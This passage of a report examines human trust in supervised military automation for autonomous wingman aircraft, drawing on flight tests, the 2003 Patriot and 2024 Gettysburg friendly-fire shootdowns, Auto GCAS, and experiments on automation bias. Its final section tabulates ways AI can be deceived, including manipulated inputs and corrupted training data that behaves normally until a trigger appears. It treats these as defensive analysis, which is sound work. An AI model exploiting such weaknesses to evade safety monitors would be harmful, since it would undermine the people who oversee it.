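In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) followed trust over a longer period. The Canadian company Ribbit fitted its autonomy software to a two-seat aeroplane that could fly with or without a pilot on board, and collected about 200 hours of test data between 2021 and 2023. Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed cockpit videos and flight data and rated their trust at each moment from 0 to 1. They also rated how much trust they had needed to leave the software in control. A person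 took over when the trust needed was higher than the trust they had.

The pilots needed more trust in the software during take-off, and the most on landing. At these times the pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch, and a sudden drop of the nose just after take-off caused distrust even when it was safe. In cruise, the software held its path more precisely than the pilot and gave a smoother ride, and trust slowly grew. But in tests that deliberately shook the aircraft, the pilots accepted larger movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control.

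While taxiing, pilots sometimes switched the software off because it accelerated and braked more gently than they would have. They were impatient, so it would have been wrong to count every takeover as a sign that the pilot thought the software unsafe.

The study has serious weaknesses as a measurement of trust. The ratings were not recorded during the flights, and the raters had carried out the original tests. They based the ratings partly on takeovers and body language, so those signs cannot independently confirm them. The paper also deals with normal flights of a single aircraft, and cannot show whether the growing trust in cruise was calibrated. Its most useful lesson for wingman aircraft is that a single trust score for a whole sortie would hide large differences between tasks.

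### What simulators leave out

Simulators are well suited to comparing interfaces. Simulator tests in Munich showed that a default altitude misled pilots and that crowded symbols made touch and gaze commands unreliable. Engineers can fix both problems before anyone flies. A display that confuses pilots in a quiet room will probably confuse them in combat too, but good results in a simulator do not show that a display will work in combat. Workload scores from a simulator are also more likely to be too low than too high.

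Dudek acknowledges that the Munich cockpit did not move, so pilots never had to hit a small symbol on a touchscreen during a hard turn. In the two most tightly controlled studies, they did not have to fly their own aircraft at all. Not having to fly may become more realistic, since Ernst and colleagues expect managing uncrewed aircraft to become one of a fighter pilot's main functions as cockpit automation takes over more of the flying. But an F-22 pilot evading a missile will still have little attention for a decision aid.

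The pilots had little time to tire. A mission of 24 groups at 20-second intervals lasts about eight minutes, and the French flights lasted 15 minutes, whereas pilots on patrol may watch their wingmen for hours before anything goes wrong. Errors were also less surprising than they would be on patrol, because the Munich pilots knew that the aids would sometimes err, and the planted errors came in one case out of six. People who expect a fault soon will look harder for it than people who have not seen one for months.

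Fear is harder still to reproduce. A pilot in a simulator cannot die or shoot down a real airliner full of passengers. Fear might make a pilot check a target more carefully, or it might narrow the pilot's attention to the nearest threat and leave the wingmen unwatched. The L-29 flights added physical stress and some real risk, but the pilots did not face enemy fire.

Pilots in the second Munich study complained that the simulated enemy fighters were too harmless and that the positions of enemy objects were known too exactly. A real opponent would also adapt to the software. Researchers could reproduce part of this by having experienced pilots play the enemy and letting them exploit any weakness they found. No two missions would then be alike, so the researchers would have less control over the experiment and would need more pilots to get a clear result.

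## Accidents and service records of supervised automation

Soldiers and sailors have supervised fast automated weapons in war, and inquiries into their mistakes describe how an approval step like the one on wingman aircraft can fail. The Patriot, a US Army missile battery that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has an unusually well-documented record. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

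### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were mainly there to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

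The battery's software classified objects partly by their flight path. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The battery also sent the aircraft a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could not send a second, unencrypted type of query because it did not have the codes.

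The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had few ways to check it. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and that the battery had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before.

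Sources disagree about how long the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the weapon to its users, says less than ten seconds. The Cove gives three minutes from classification to the Tornado's destruction, which would include the missile's flight. The Ministry's figure is probably the best, because the British inquiry had the Tornado's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

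If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew had practised recognising threats more than false alarms. Waiting is also easier to recommend in hindsight, because a crew that waited while a real anti-radiation missile approached might have died.

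Commanders then wanted a second check before each shot. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In April, radar interference produced a false track that the software labelled a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare the launchers, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot.

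The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew they had engaged an aircraft, but on either account all three groups made the same mistake.

The Tornado's loss was a commission error, since the crew acted on a wrong classification. The second case also involved confusion about modes. Under the new safeguard, the meaning of a routine order depended on a setting at the batteries, which the officer either did not know or forgot under pressure.

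The Air Force responded by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so in Hawley's view the rule took Patriot out of combat. Patriot did not need to stop any more missiles, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested.

### How operators became monitors

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He traces the shootdowns to decisions made long before the war. Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works much lower, among airliners and returning fighters. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement other than by stopping it.

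The Army initially advised crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles came too fast for crews to work through each engagement by hand, so they switched to automatic mode. The apparent success made the Army confident, and it then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach the training courses.

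The operators' job had meanwhile changed from controlling engagements to watching the software control them. In 2004, Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Training still consisted largely of drills in fixed procedures, which a crew could pass without ever having to decide that the software was wrong. The Army also often put inexperienced people in key positions.

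Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system", even if the crew has the authority to stop it. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he had a personal stake in this explanation. But others reached similar conclusions. The British inquiry named training and firing doctrine as contributory factors. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

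The board gave equipment problems at least as much weight. The encrypted IFF system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the links between air-defence systems were too weak to give crews a shared picture. Better training might have made the crew that fired on the Tornado more suspicious of the symbol, but it could not have fixed the aircraft's IFF or supplied the missing radios.

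The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators to question the software's classifications. Because two people in a van no longer seemed enough, it also tested a Fire Coordination Center, a larger command post modelled on those aboard Navy cruisers.

Training time did not grow much, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before mastering this one. In a test of new Patriot software in about 2006, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley wrote in 2017 that such errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. Operators had learned to handle situations like the 2003 accidents better than new ones.

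### Aegis and the opposite error

The US Navy's Aegis system, which controls radars and missiles on cruisers and destroyers, can also fire by itself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares it with Patriot to show how two organisations can use similar automation differently. Aegis crews can switch on individual automatic functions, such as IFF queries within a chosen area, without letting the system fire by itself. Several sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do so by hand even in an automatic mode.

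| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual approach | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 guidance | Doctrine and training favour decisions by the crew |
| What training stressed | Drills, fast reactions and trust in the system | Equipment faults and the crew's own responsibility |
| Aircraft shot down by mistake | Tornado and F/A-18, 2003 (three deaths) | Iran Air 655, 1988 (nearly 300 deaths); F/A-18F, 2024 (no deaths) |

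Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. The person's approval gave little protection because they relied on the same classification as the software.

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The crew instead reported a military aircraft that was descending.

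Kahn and colleagues present this as a bias against automation. They may be right, but they also write that the crew did not seem to recognise what the system was showing them. People who expect an attack can misread a correct display without deciding to distrust it. Teaching a crew that the software is reliable would help with distrust but do little to stop them misreading a number under fire.

A crew that distrusts its equipment is not necessarily slower to shoot. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF might malfunction, but told sailors that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that advice could also have fired at the Tornado.

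The contrast between the services weakened a month after Kahn and colleagues published it. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The first jet's crew ejected and survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports the Navy's finding that the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile during an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces. The ship's IFF and datalink had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was not working.

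The cruiser had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group and had missed the planning for the group's strikes on Houthi targets the day before. Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Investigators still held the captain responsible, finding that the decision to shoot was wrong given the information available. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and found that the IFF problem also affected other ships.

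Aegis's larger crew could therefore still make a shared mistake. The comparison still plausibly explains how an organisation can encourage or discourage reliance on software, but it cannot isolate the effect of the organisation's policy because ships and land batteries also differ in their missions, staffing and surroundings.

### Why the accidents give no error rate

Accident investigators can compare recordings, settings and testimony to establish how a failure happened, for example that a particular order in a particular mode launched a missile. One well-documented case proves that such a failure is possible, but estimating how often it happens also requires counting the times it could have happened and did not.

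Hawley gives Patriot's friendly-fire rate in 2003 as two out of 11 engagements by American units, or 18%. The Defense Science Board instead estimated how many times Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 batteries, so the Board put the number in the millions. If there were two million observations, the two friendly-fire engagements would be a rate of one in a million.

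Both figures describe the same events. The 18% is high largely because there were few Iraqi missiles to shoot at. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at defended areas instead of nine, and the batteries had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 2% of engagements. Likewise, a wingman that misidentifies one airliner in 100,000 might seem very reliable over a year of peacetime patrols, yet its mistakes might account for a large share of the shots in a war with few enemy aircraft.

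Eleven engagements is a very small sample. If the engagements were independent, two errors in 11 would be compatible with a true error rate of about 2% to 52%. They were not independent, because commanders changed the procedure after the first shootdown.

The accidents also do not show how often people caught the software's mistakes. In *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, describes operators seeing missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. Crews evidently did not fire at all of these false targets, but no published inquiry gives the number they rejected, so nobody can calculate how much protection the operators provided.

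Human fighter pilots also shoot down friendly aircraft. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter of shooting them down. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that another American aircraft shot down a US F-16 on 4 December 2026. Everyone on board the downed aircraft survived. The investigations may yet find that automation contributed, but the fair comparison for a supervised wingman is still a human pilot in the same conditions, who also makes mistakes.

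### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has had much more success with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which it began fitting to F-16s in September 2014. The software monitors the aircraft while the pilot flies. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the software takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, or focus so closely on a target that they don't notice the ground. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

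Auto GCAS takes over only after a pilot would normally have pulled up, so it rarely interrupts a pilot who is in control. Suppose pilots make 10,000 steep dives and recover safely from all but one. Software that took over much earlier would interrupt thousands of safe dives to prevent one crash, and pilots would probably switch it off.

The system's designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", so its main task comes last, as Hobbs and Li point out. The software checks its own hardware and data before it acts, and engineers can adjust how much risk it accepts for different missions. Because the system acts late, an error in the calculated height or flight path leaves little time to recover.

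In one of the first saves, Auto GCAS recovered an F-16 during a strafing attack "at the very last possible second", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes another save, in which an allied trainee had passed out from the force of a turn.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page gives the highest published count of saves, 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Hobbs and Li gave the same figures in 2023, so the count may be out of date. Each save is fairly convincing because the system acts only after the pilot has missed the normal moment to recover. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but that figure is an estimate of its capability, not a rate observed in service.

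The Auto GCAS record is biased towards successes because the system's makers publicise saves. Patriot's record has the opposite bias, since inquiries concentrate on failures. The published totals of Auto GCAS saves do not come with the number of unnecessary pull-ups or of crashes that the system failed to prevent.

Psychologists have studied pilots' trust in Auto GCAS in some depth. Hobbs and Li cite work in which operators' impressions improved as they became familiar with the system and saw it behave as engineers had explained. They also cite a pilot who thought that one mistake would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Both findings support using one simple manoeuvre that pilots can learn to expect. But one pilot's prediction is weaker evidence than a record of how often pilots turned the system off, and pilots might also report a good impression if they had begun diving lower because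 they relied on the software to catch mistakes.

Air forces continue to adopt Auto GCAS. The system moved to the F-35 in 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. In 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reported that the US Navy would begin fitting it to two more types of jet, and Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Lockheed Martin would supply it for Israeli F-16s.

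### What carries over to wingman aircraft

Patriot and Aegis follow rules that engineers wrote, whereas a wingman's mission autonomy may have learned its behaviour. After the Tornado's loss, the British inquiry could identify which criteria were too broad and recommend tighter ones. If learned software mistook an airliner for a bomber, investigators could replay the data and perhaps reproduce the error, but they might find no rule to change. Retraining the software could also create a new error. Instructors could teach pilots the known failures but would not know how complete the list was.

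The supervisors' mistakes depend less on how the software works. A Patriot operator saw a symbol for a missile, and an F-22 pilot would see a label such as "hostile", whether written rules or a neural network had produced it. The pilot has some advantages, including a separate set of sensors on the fighter, but must also fly an aircraft while deciding, which the Patriot operators did not have to do.

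As with the order that led to the F/A-18's loss, an order to a wingman could trigger an unintended shot. Suppose a pilot approves a target, tells the wingman to hold fire, and later sends it forward again for a better view. If the earlier approval is still active, the wingman might shoot. The cockpit display should therefore show which approvals are still active and what the next order will trigger, and crews should practise cancelling approvals.

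Crews also need to know when a check is not working. The Tornado's crew did not know that their IFF had failed, and the Gettysburg's sailors did not know that theirs had a fault. If a display shows only "no reply", a pilot cannot tell whether the other aircraft failed to respond or the wingman's own equipment failed to send the interrogation signal. Agreement between two wingmen would add little confidence if both ran the same software on the same data, because both could make the same mistake, as three groups of Patriot operators did.

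Auto GCAS offers a way to limit some consequences of learned behaviour. Hobbs and Li describe run-time assurance, in which a simple program with known rules monitors a more complex one and corrects any output that would break a safety limit. Engineers could use such a monitor to keep a wingman above the ground, inside its assigned area and away from crewed fighters. It could also act earlier than Auto GCAS does, because the wingman has no pilot on board who would be annoyed by early corrections. A sudden turn could still surprise a pilot flying nearby.

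The guard is only as dependable as the equipment that carries out its corrections. The autopilot fault behind the April 2026 crash might also have stopped a guard from working if it relied on the same autopilot. Guarding against target misidentification is harder. Engineers can write a rule for a minimum height and test it against a map, but they have no equally simple rule for deciding whether a distant aircraft is an airliner, so the commander still does most of that checking.

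## Surveys and survey experiments with military personnel

In a survey experiment, researchers can count how often people reject software's mistakes, because they decide when the advice is wrong and record each person's response. No published inquiry into the Patriot shootdowns counted how often crews did this. Other surveys ask service members what kinds of AI they would trust. Most of the people in these studies were cadets, soldiers or senior officers at war colleges, and none of the studies tested people while they were flying a fighter.

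### Cadets and the public identify aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly visible aircraft.

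After each answer, the cadet usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep the answer or change it. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

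The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice, by the paper's count | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong (95% confidence interval) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) |

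The percentages in the last row are higher because they cover only the rounds in which the AI was wrong. They also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. On either measure, cadets made commission errors less than half as often as the public. The difference is statistically significant, although it is based on only 20 errors by cadets.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were equally prone to algorithm aversion, but their figures may not measure it. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Yet with 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there would be about 524 rounds with AI advice. They analysed 516, so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed. A cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would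 then count as having rejected good advice. The true rate of aversion could be far below 44%. The count of commission errors does not have this problem, because people can only switch to an answer they have not already given.

Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5%) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%), while the public's rates were almost identical (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to cadets. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust. Giving weight to a test record is sensible, but the descriptions were unrelated to how often the advice was right, so the experiment could not show whether cadets' reliance matched the adviser's real accuracy.

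### Why the result does not prove that training works

Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), presents the result as evidence for training. Kahn and colleagues think training is a likely cause but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the academy may attract or select people already good at this kind of task. The cadets were also more often male (72% against 43%) and studying science or engineering (59% against 36%).

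Other differences come from how the researchers collected the data. The public respondents came from nine countries and took the test three years earlier, before much of the recent spread of AI tools. The cadets were volunteers from a compulsory course, and 45% of those invited finished the survey. They earned a small course bonus for finishing, whether or not their answers were right.

Another possible explanation is that cadets resisted bad advice because they were better at recognising aircraft, not because they understood AI better. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is close to guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. Practice scores did not significantly predict commission errors in the statistical model, which counts against this explanation, but five rounds give only a rough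 measure of skill. Knowledge and experience of AI did not predict the errors either, which weakens the case that AI education made the difference.

Testing the same cadets on arrival and before graduation would give better evidence. Experiments that randomly assign who receives the training provide even stronger evidence.

The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a study of 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Britain, China and Russia, with only city residents sampled in the last two. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew most. They compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate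 their own competence.

If the same pattern holds for pilots, a short introduction to AI could make them rely on a wingman more than they should. The study is weak evidence for that, since people's knowledge of AI was not randomly assigned and may be correlated with other traits. It also included few experts, as only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both of its knowledge questions correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

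### What officers and cadets say they would trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare officers for the highest ranks. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, including accuracy, autonomy and expected casualties. This design, a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature changes the rating.

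*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports the results on a scale from 0 to 1. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, reducing trust by 0.31 from the lowest level to the highest. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision. Full autonomy reduced trust by 0.09 compared with control shared between human and machine, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference.

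One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. A wingman with 95 percent precision would wrongly identify one target in 20, which would be very dangerous near airliners. Squadrons would need to convert such percentages into numbers of wrong shots before asking pilots what they would accept.

Lushenko repeated the survey in November 2023 with nearly 500 university students training to become officers. In *Trust but verify* (2024), Lushenko reports that these cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. It may therefore be harder to persuade pilots of their generation to check an autonomous wingman than to use one.

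However, ratings of trust are a poor guide to what people will do. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers may approve technologies they do not trust. The surveys also could not reproduce the fatigue and anxiety of a crisis, and the war-college officers were not a representative sample of the US military. Lushenko presents the 2026 results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the survey question concerned a technology that army forces use against an enemy of equal strength. That technology is more like a wingman aircraft than like software advising a president, but it is not very similar to either.

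### When advice has little influence

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a 2024 experiment with 81 Australian trainee officers. Each watched 12 short video clips in which a stranger approached friendly troops. Participants controlled a simulated remote weapon and could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels on people and objects like those an AI would add, and some of these labels were wrong. The experiment found little sign that participants took notice of the AI, which people must do to show either algorithm aversion or automation bias.

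Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether participants made the correct decision, even though participants often made mistakes that correct labels could have helped them avoid. In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. The estimates for the sharper footage imply that participants decided correctly about 93% of the time with the rifle but only about 29% with the camera, so they often shot someone who posed no threat.

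Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants preferred to trust their own eyes, and that a warning that labels could be wrong may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. If so, telling pilots only that a wingman's software can err might lead them to discard its good advice too. But the experiment did not compare warned and unwarned participants, and with a sample of 81 it could have missed a moderate effect of the labels.

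*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes an experiment that tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a close replica of a real targeting aid, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), a summary by one of the researchers, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was largest when many civilians might be harmed, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The experiment found no automation bias.

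This supports giving pilots some of the evidence behind a wingman's recommendation, at least when they have time to read it. It does not show that the evidence improved their decisions, because being more willing to approve strikes helps only if the recommendations are right.

### Asking soldiers who use the weapons

A US Army armaments laboratory has tried to measure trust among soldiers using or watching real and simulated robotic weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe six events with 114 soldiers, most of them infantry. The events ranged from a tabletop wargame with 13 soldiers to live firing with armed drones and four-legged robots. At several events, soldiers filled in questionnaires before and after training, and again after using the weapons.

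The live-fire event came closest to testing calibrated trust. Three groups used drones that performed with varying success, so researchers could check whether trust followed performance. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. One of the robots also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users completed a round of practice. Failures like these are hard to reproduce in an online survey.

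Mezzacappa and colleagues have not published the trust scores, so outsiders cannot tell how soldiers reacted. In their analysis, answers fell into four groups, one of which combined positive questions about trust in a way the researchers had not expected. They concluded that the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. An air force that surveys pilots after Emerald Flag could have the same problem and would benefit from testing its questions before relying on the answers.

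### Over-reliance and under-reliance compared

The experiments disagree about which error is more common, partly because they measured different things.

| Group | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | Followed about 8% of wrong AI advice | Unclear, because the count may include agreement |
| Comparable public | Followed about 18% of wrong AI advice | Unclear, for the same reason |
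| Australian trainee officers | No significant effect of wrong labels | No significant benefit from right labels |
| Israeli personnel | None found | Approved strikes less readily on AI advice, unless given more detail |

Part of the difference is probably due to what people could see for themselves. The Australians could watch the stranger, and the cadets had a picture to check. A fighter pilot may have only a symbol for an aircraft many miles away, as the Patriot crews did, and so may depend more on the software.

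How often an AI is wrong can also affect how much people rely on it. About half of the advice in the West Point experiment was wrong. When there are only two possible answers, advice that is right half the time is no better than guessing, and people lose nothing by ignoring it. Zerilli and colleagues argue that people stop paying attention to reliable AI. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues gives this some support, as it found more automation-bias errors when automated help was consistently very accurate. The low rates of over-reliance in these experiments may therefore understate the problem on a long patrol with a dependable wingman.

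The cadets also had to answer before they saw the AI's advice, whereas a wingman's display might present a target already labelled "hostile". Answering first may have helped the cadets, although the small comparison in Munich found no benefit from it. In the Israeli experiment, rejecting the software's advice meant not attacking, so some of the reluctance to follow it may reflect caution about killing civilians rather than distrust of AI.

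None of these experiments measured omission errors. In the West Point design, people could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice, so they could not catch a problem that the AI had failed to mention. A wingman's commander has to catch such problems throughout a sortie.

### What the Mitchell Institute wanted in 2022

Few fighter pilots appear in these samples, but Penney (2022), a former F-16 pilot, set out in detail what crews would need. Penney wrote *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* for the Mitchell Institute, a think tank linked to the Air & Space Forces Association. The paper is a policy argument that draws on comments from operators and engineers, not a survey of pilots. Penney's main complaint was that developers were concentrating on what the aircraft could do and leaving pilots out of decisions about how to work with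 them. Losey (2022), in *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*, reported Penney's warning that pilots might not fully trust the aircraft as a result.

One Air Force operator told Penney that, for use in war, the technology was "not much farther along than PowerPoint". That is no longer true after the flight tests of 2025 and 2026. The table compares Penney's more specific demands with the public record as of December 2026.

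| Demand in 2022 | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Give operators early aircraft to experiment with | Yes, through the Experimental Operations Unit |
| Let ordinary squadron pilots train with the aircraft regularly | No, the aircraft are still in testing |
| Build the controls into the fighter's own displays instead of adding a tablet | Not in the published tests, which have usually relied on tablets |
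| Let pilots switch between detailed orders and broad goals | Partly: an F-22 pilot gave an MQ-20 both waypoint changes and a patrol task |
| Agree on what the aircraft will do without communications | Unknown |
| Keep the pilot's workload manageable | Not shown with several wingmen, and Cropsey still warns of overload |
| Warn the pilot in flight when data or software may be corrupted | Unknown |

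The demand for flexible control may be the hardest to satisfy. Penney points out that a pilot may need to give a wingman detailed orders when something unexpected happens, because its software may not have been trained for that situation. But this is also when the pilot is busiest and most needs the wingman to operate without help. A better display would let the pilot give orders faster, but the pilot would still have to notice that the wingman could not handle the situation.

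Penney therefore wanted separate software on each aircraft to monitor the autonomy and alert the pilot to problems. The software would have to distinguish harmless disturbances in the sensor data from enemy interference, and in serious cases take over from the autonomy and send the aircraft home.

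## Tests of how military AI can be deceived or degraded

Penney wanted software that could warn a pilot about enemy interference. To build it, designers need to know what that interference does to an aircraft. An AI vulnerability is a way that an enemy, or conditions unlike those in training, can make an AI system fail. An adversarial attack deliberately manipulates the system's inputs or training data to make it err. Most of the physical tests described here involve software that detects vehicles in overhead images, so they apply more directly to ground attack than to air combat.

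### Six vulnerabilities and their signs

The Air Force has not published a list of signs and checks for the FQ-42 or FQ-44, so those in this table are based on how such systems generally work.

| Vulnerability | Function affected | What the commander might see | High confidence while wrong? | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions unlike the training data, such as new terrain or aircraft types | Target recognition, tactics | Labels that keep changing or make no sense | Yes | The fighter's own sensors |
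| Decoys and camouflage | Target detection and identification | A convincing false target, or an empty area where intelligence expects a target | Yes for a decoy; a hidden target gets no score | A different kind of sensor, or another viewing angle |
| Manipulated inputs, such as patterns designed to confuse the software | Mainly image recognition | An object that is missing, split in two or wrongly labelled | Yes | Radar, or a person looking at the image |
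| Corrupted training data | Any learned function | Normal behaviour until a particular object or signal appears | Yes | The fighter's own sensors, or software trained on separate data |
| Jammed or false navigation and link signals | Navigation, coordination, receiving orders | Gaps and delays under jamming; a smooth track in the wrong place with false signals | Yes with false signals; less likely with jamming | The fighter's radar fix on the wingman; a read-back of orders |
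| Learned tactics that an enemy can provoke | Manoeuvre and coordination | A wingman that leaves its position whenever the enemy makes a certain move | Yes | A comparison of the wingman's position with its task |

A high confidence score offers little protection against these failures. Many classifiers convert raw match scores into percentages that add up to 100% across the categories they know. Suppose software that knows only fighters, bombers and tankers detects a business jet and gives those categories raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The usual formula raises the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives "fighter" 94% confidence. That figure means only that "fighter" fits better than the other two labels, and the jet may not fit any of them well.

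A pilot who approves an attack on a decoy makes a commission error. Successful camouflage keeps a target off the display, so the pilot has no label to question and may make an omission error.

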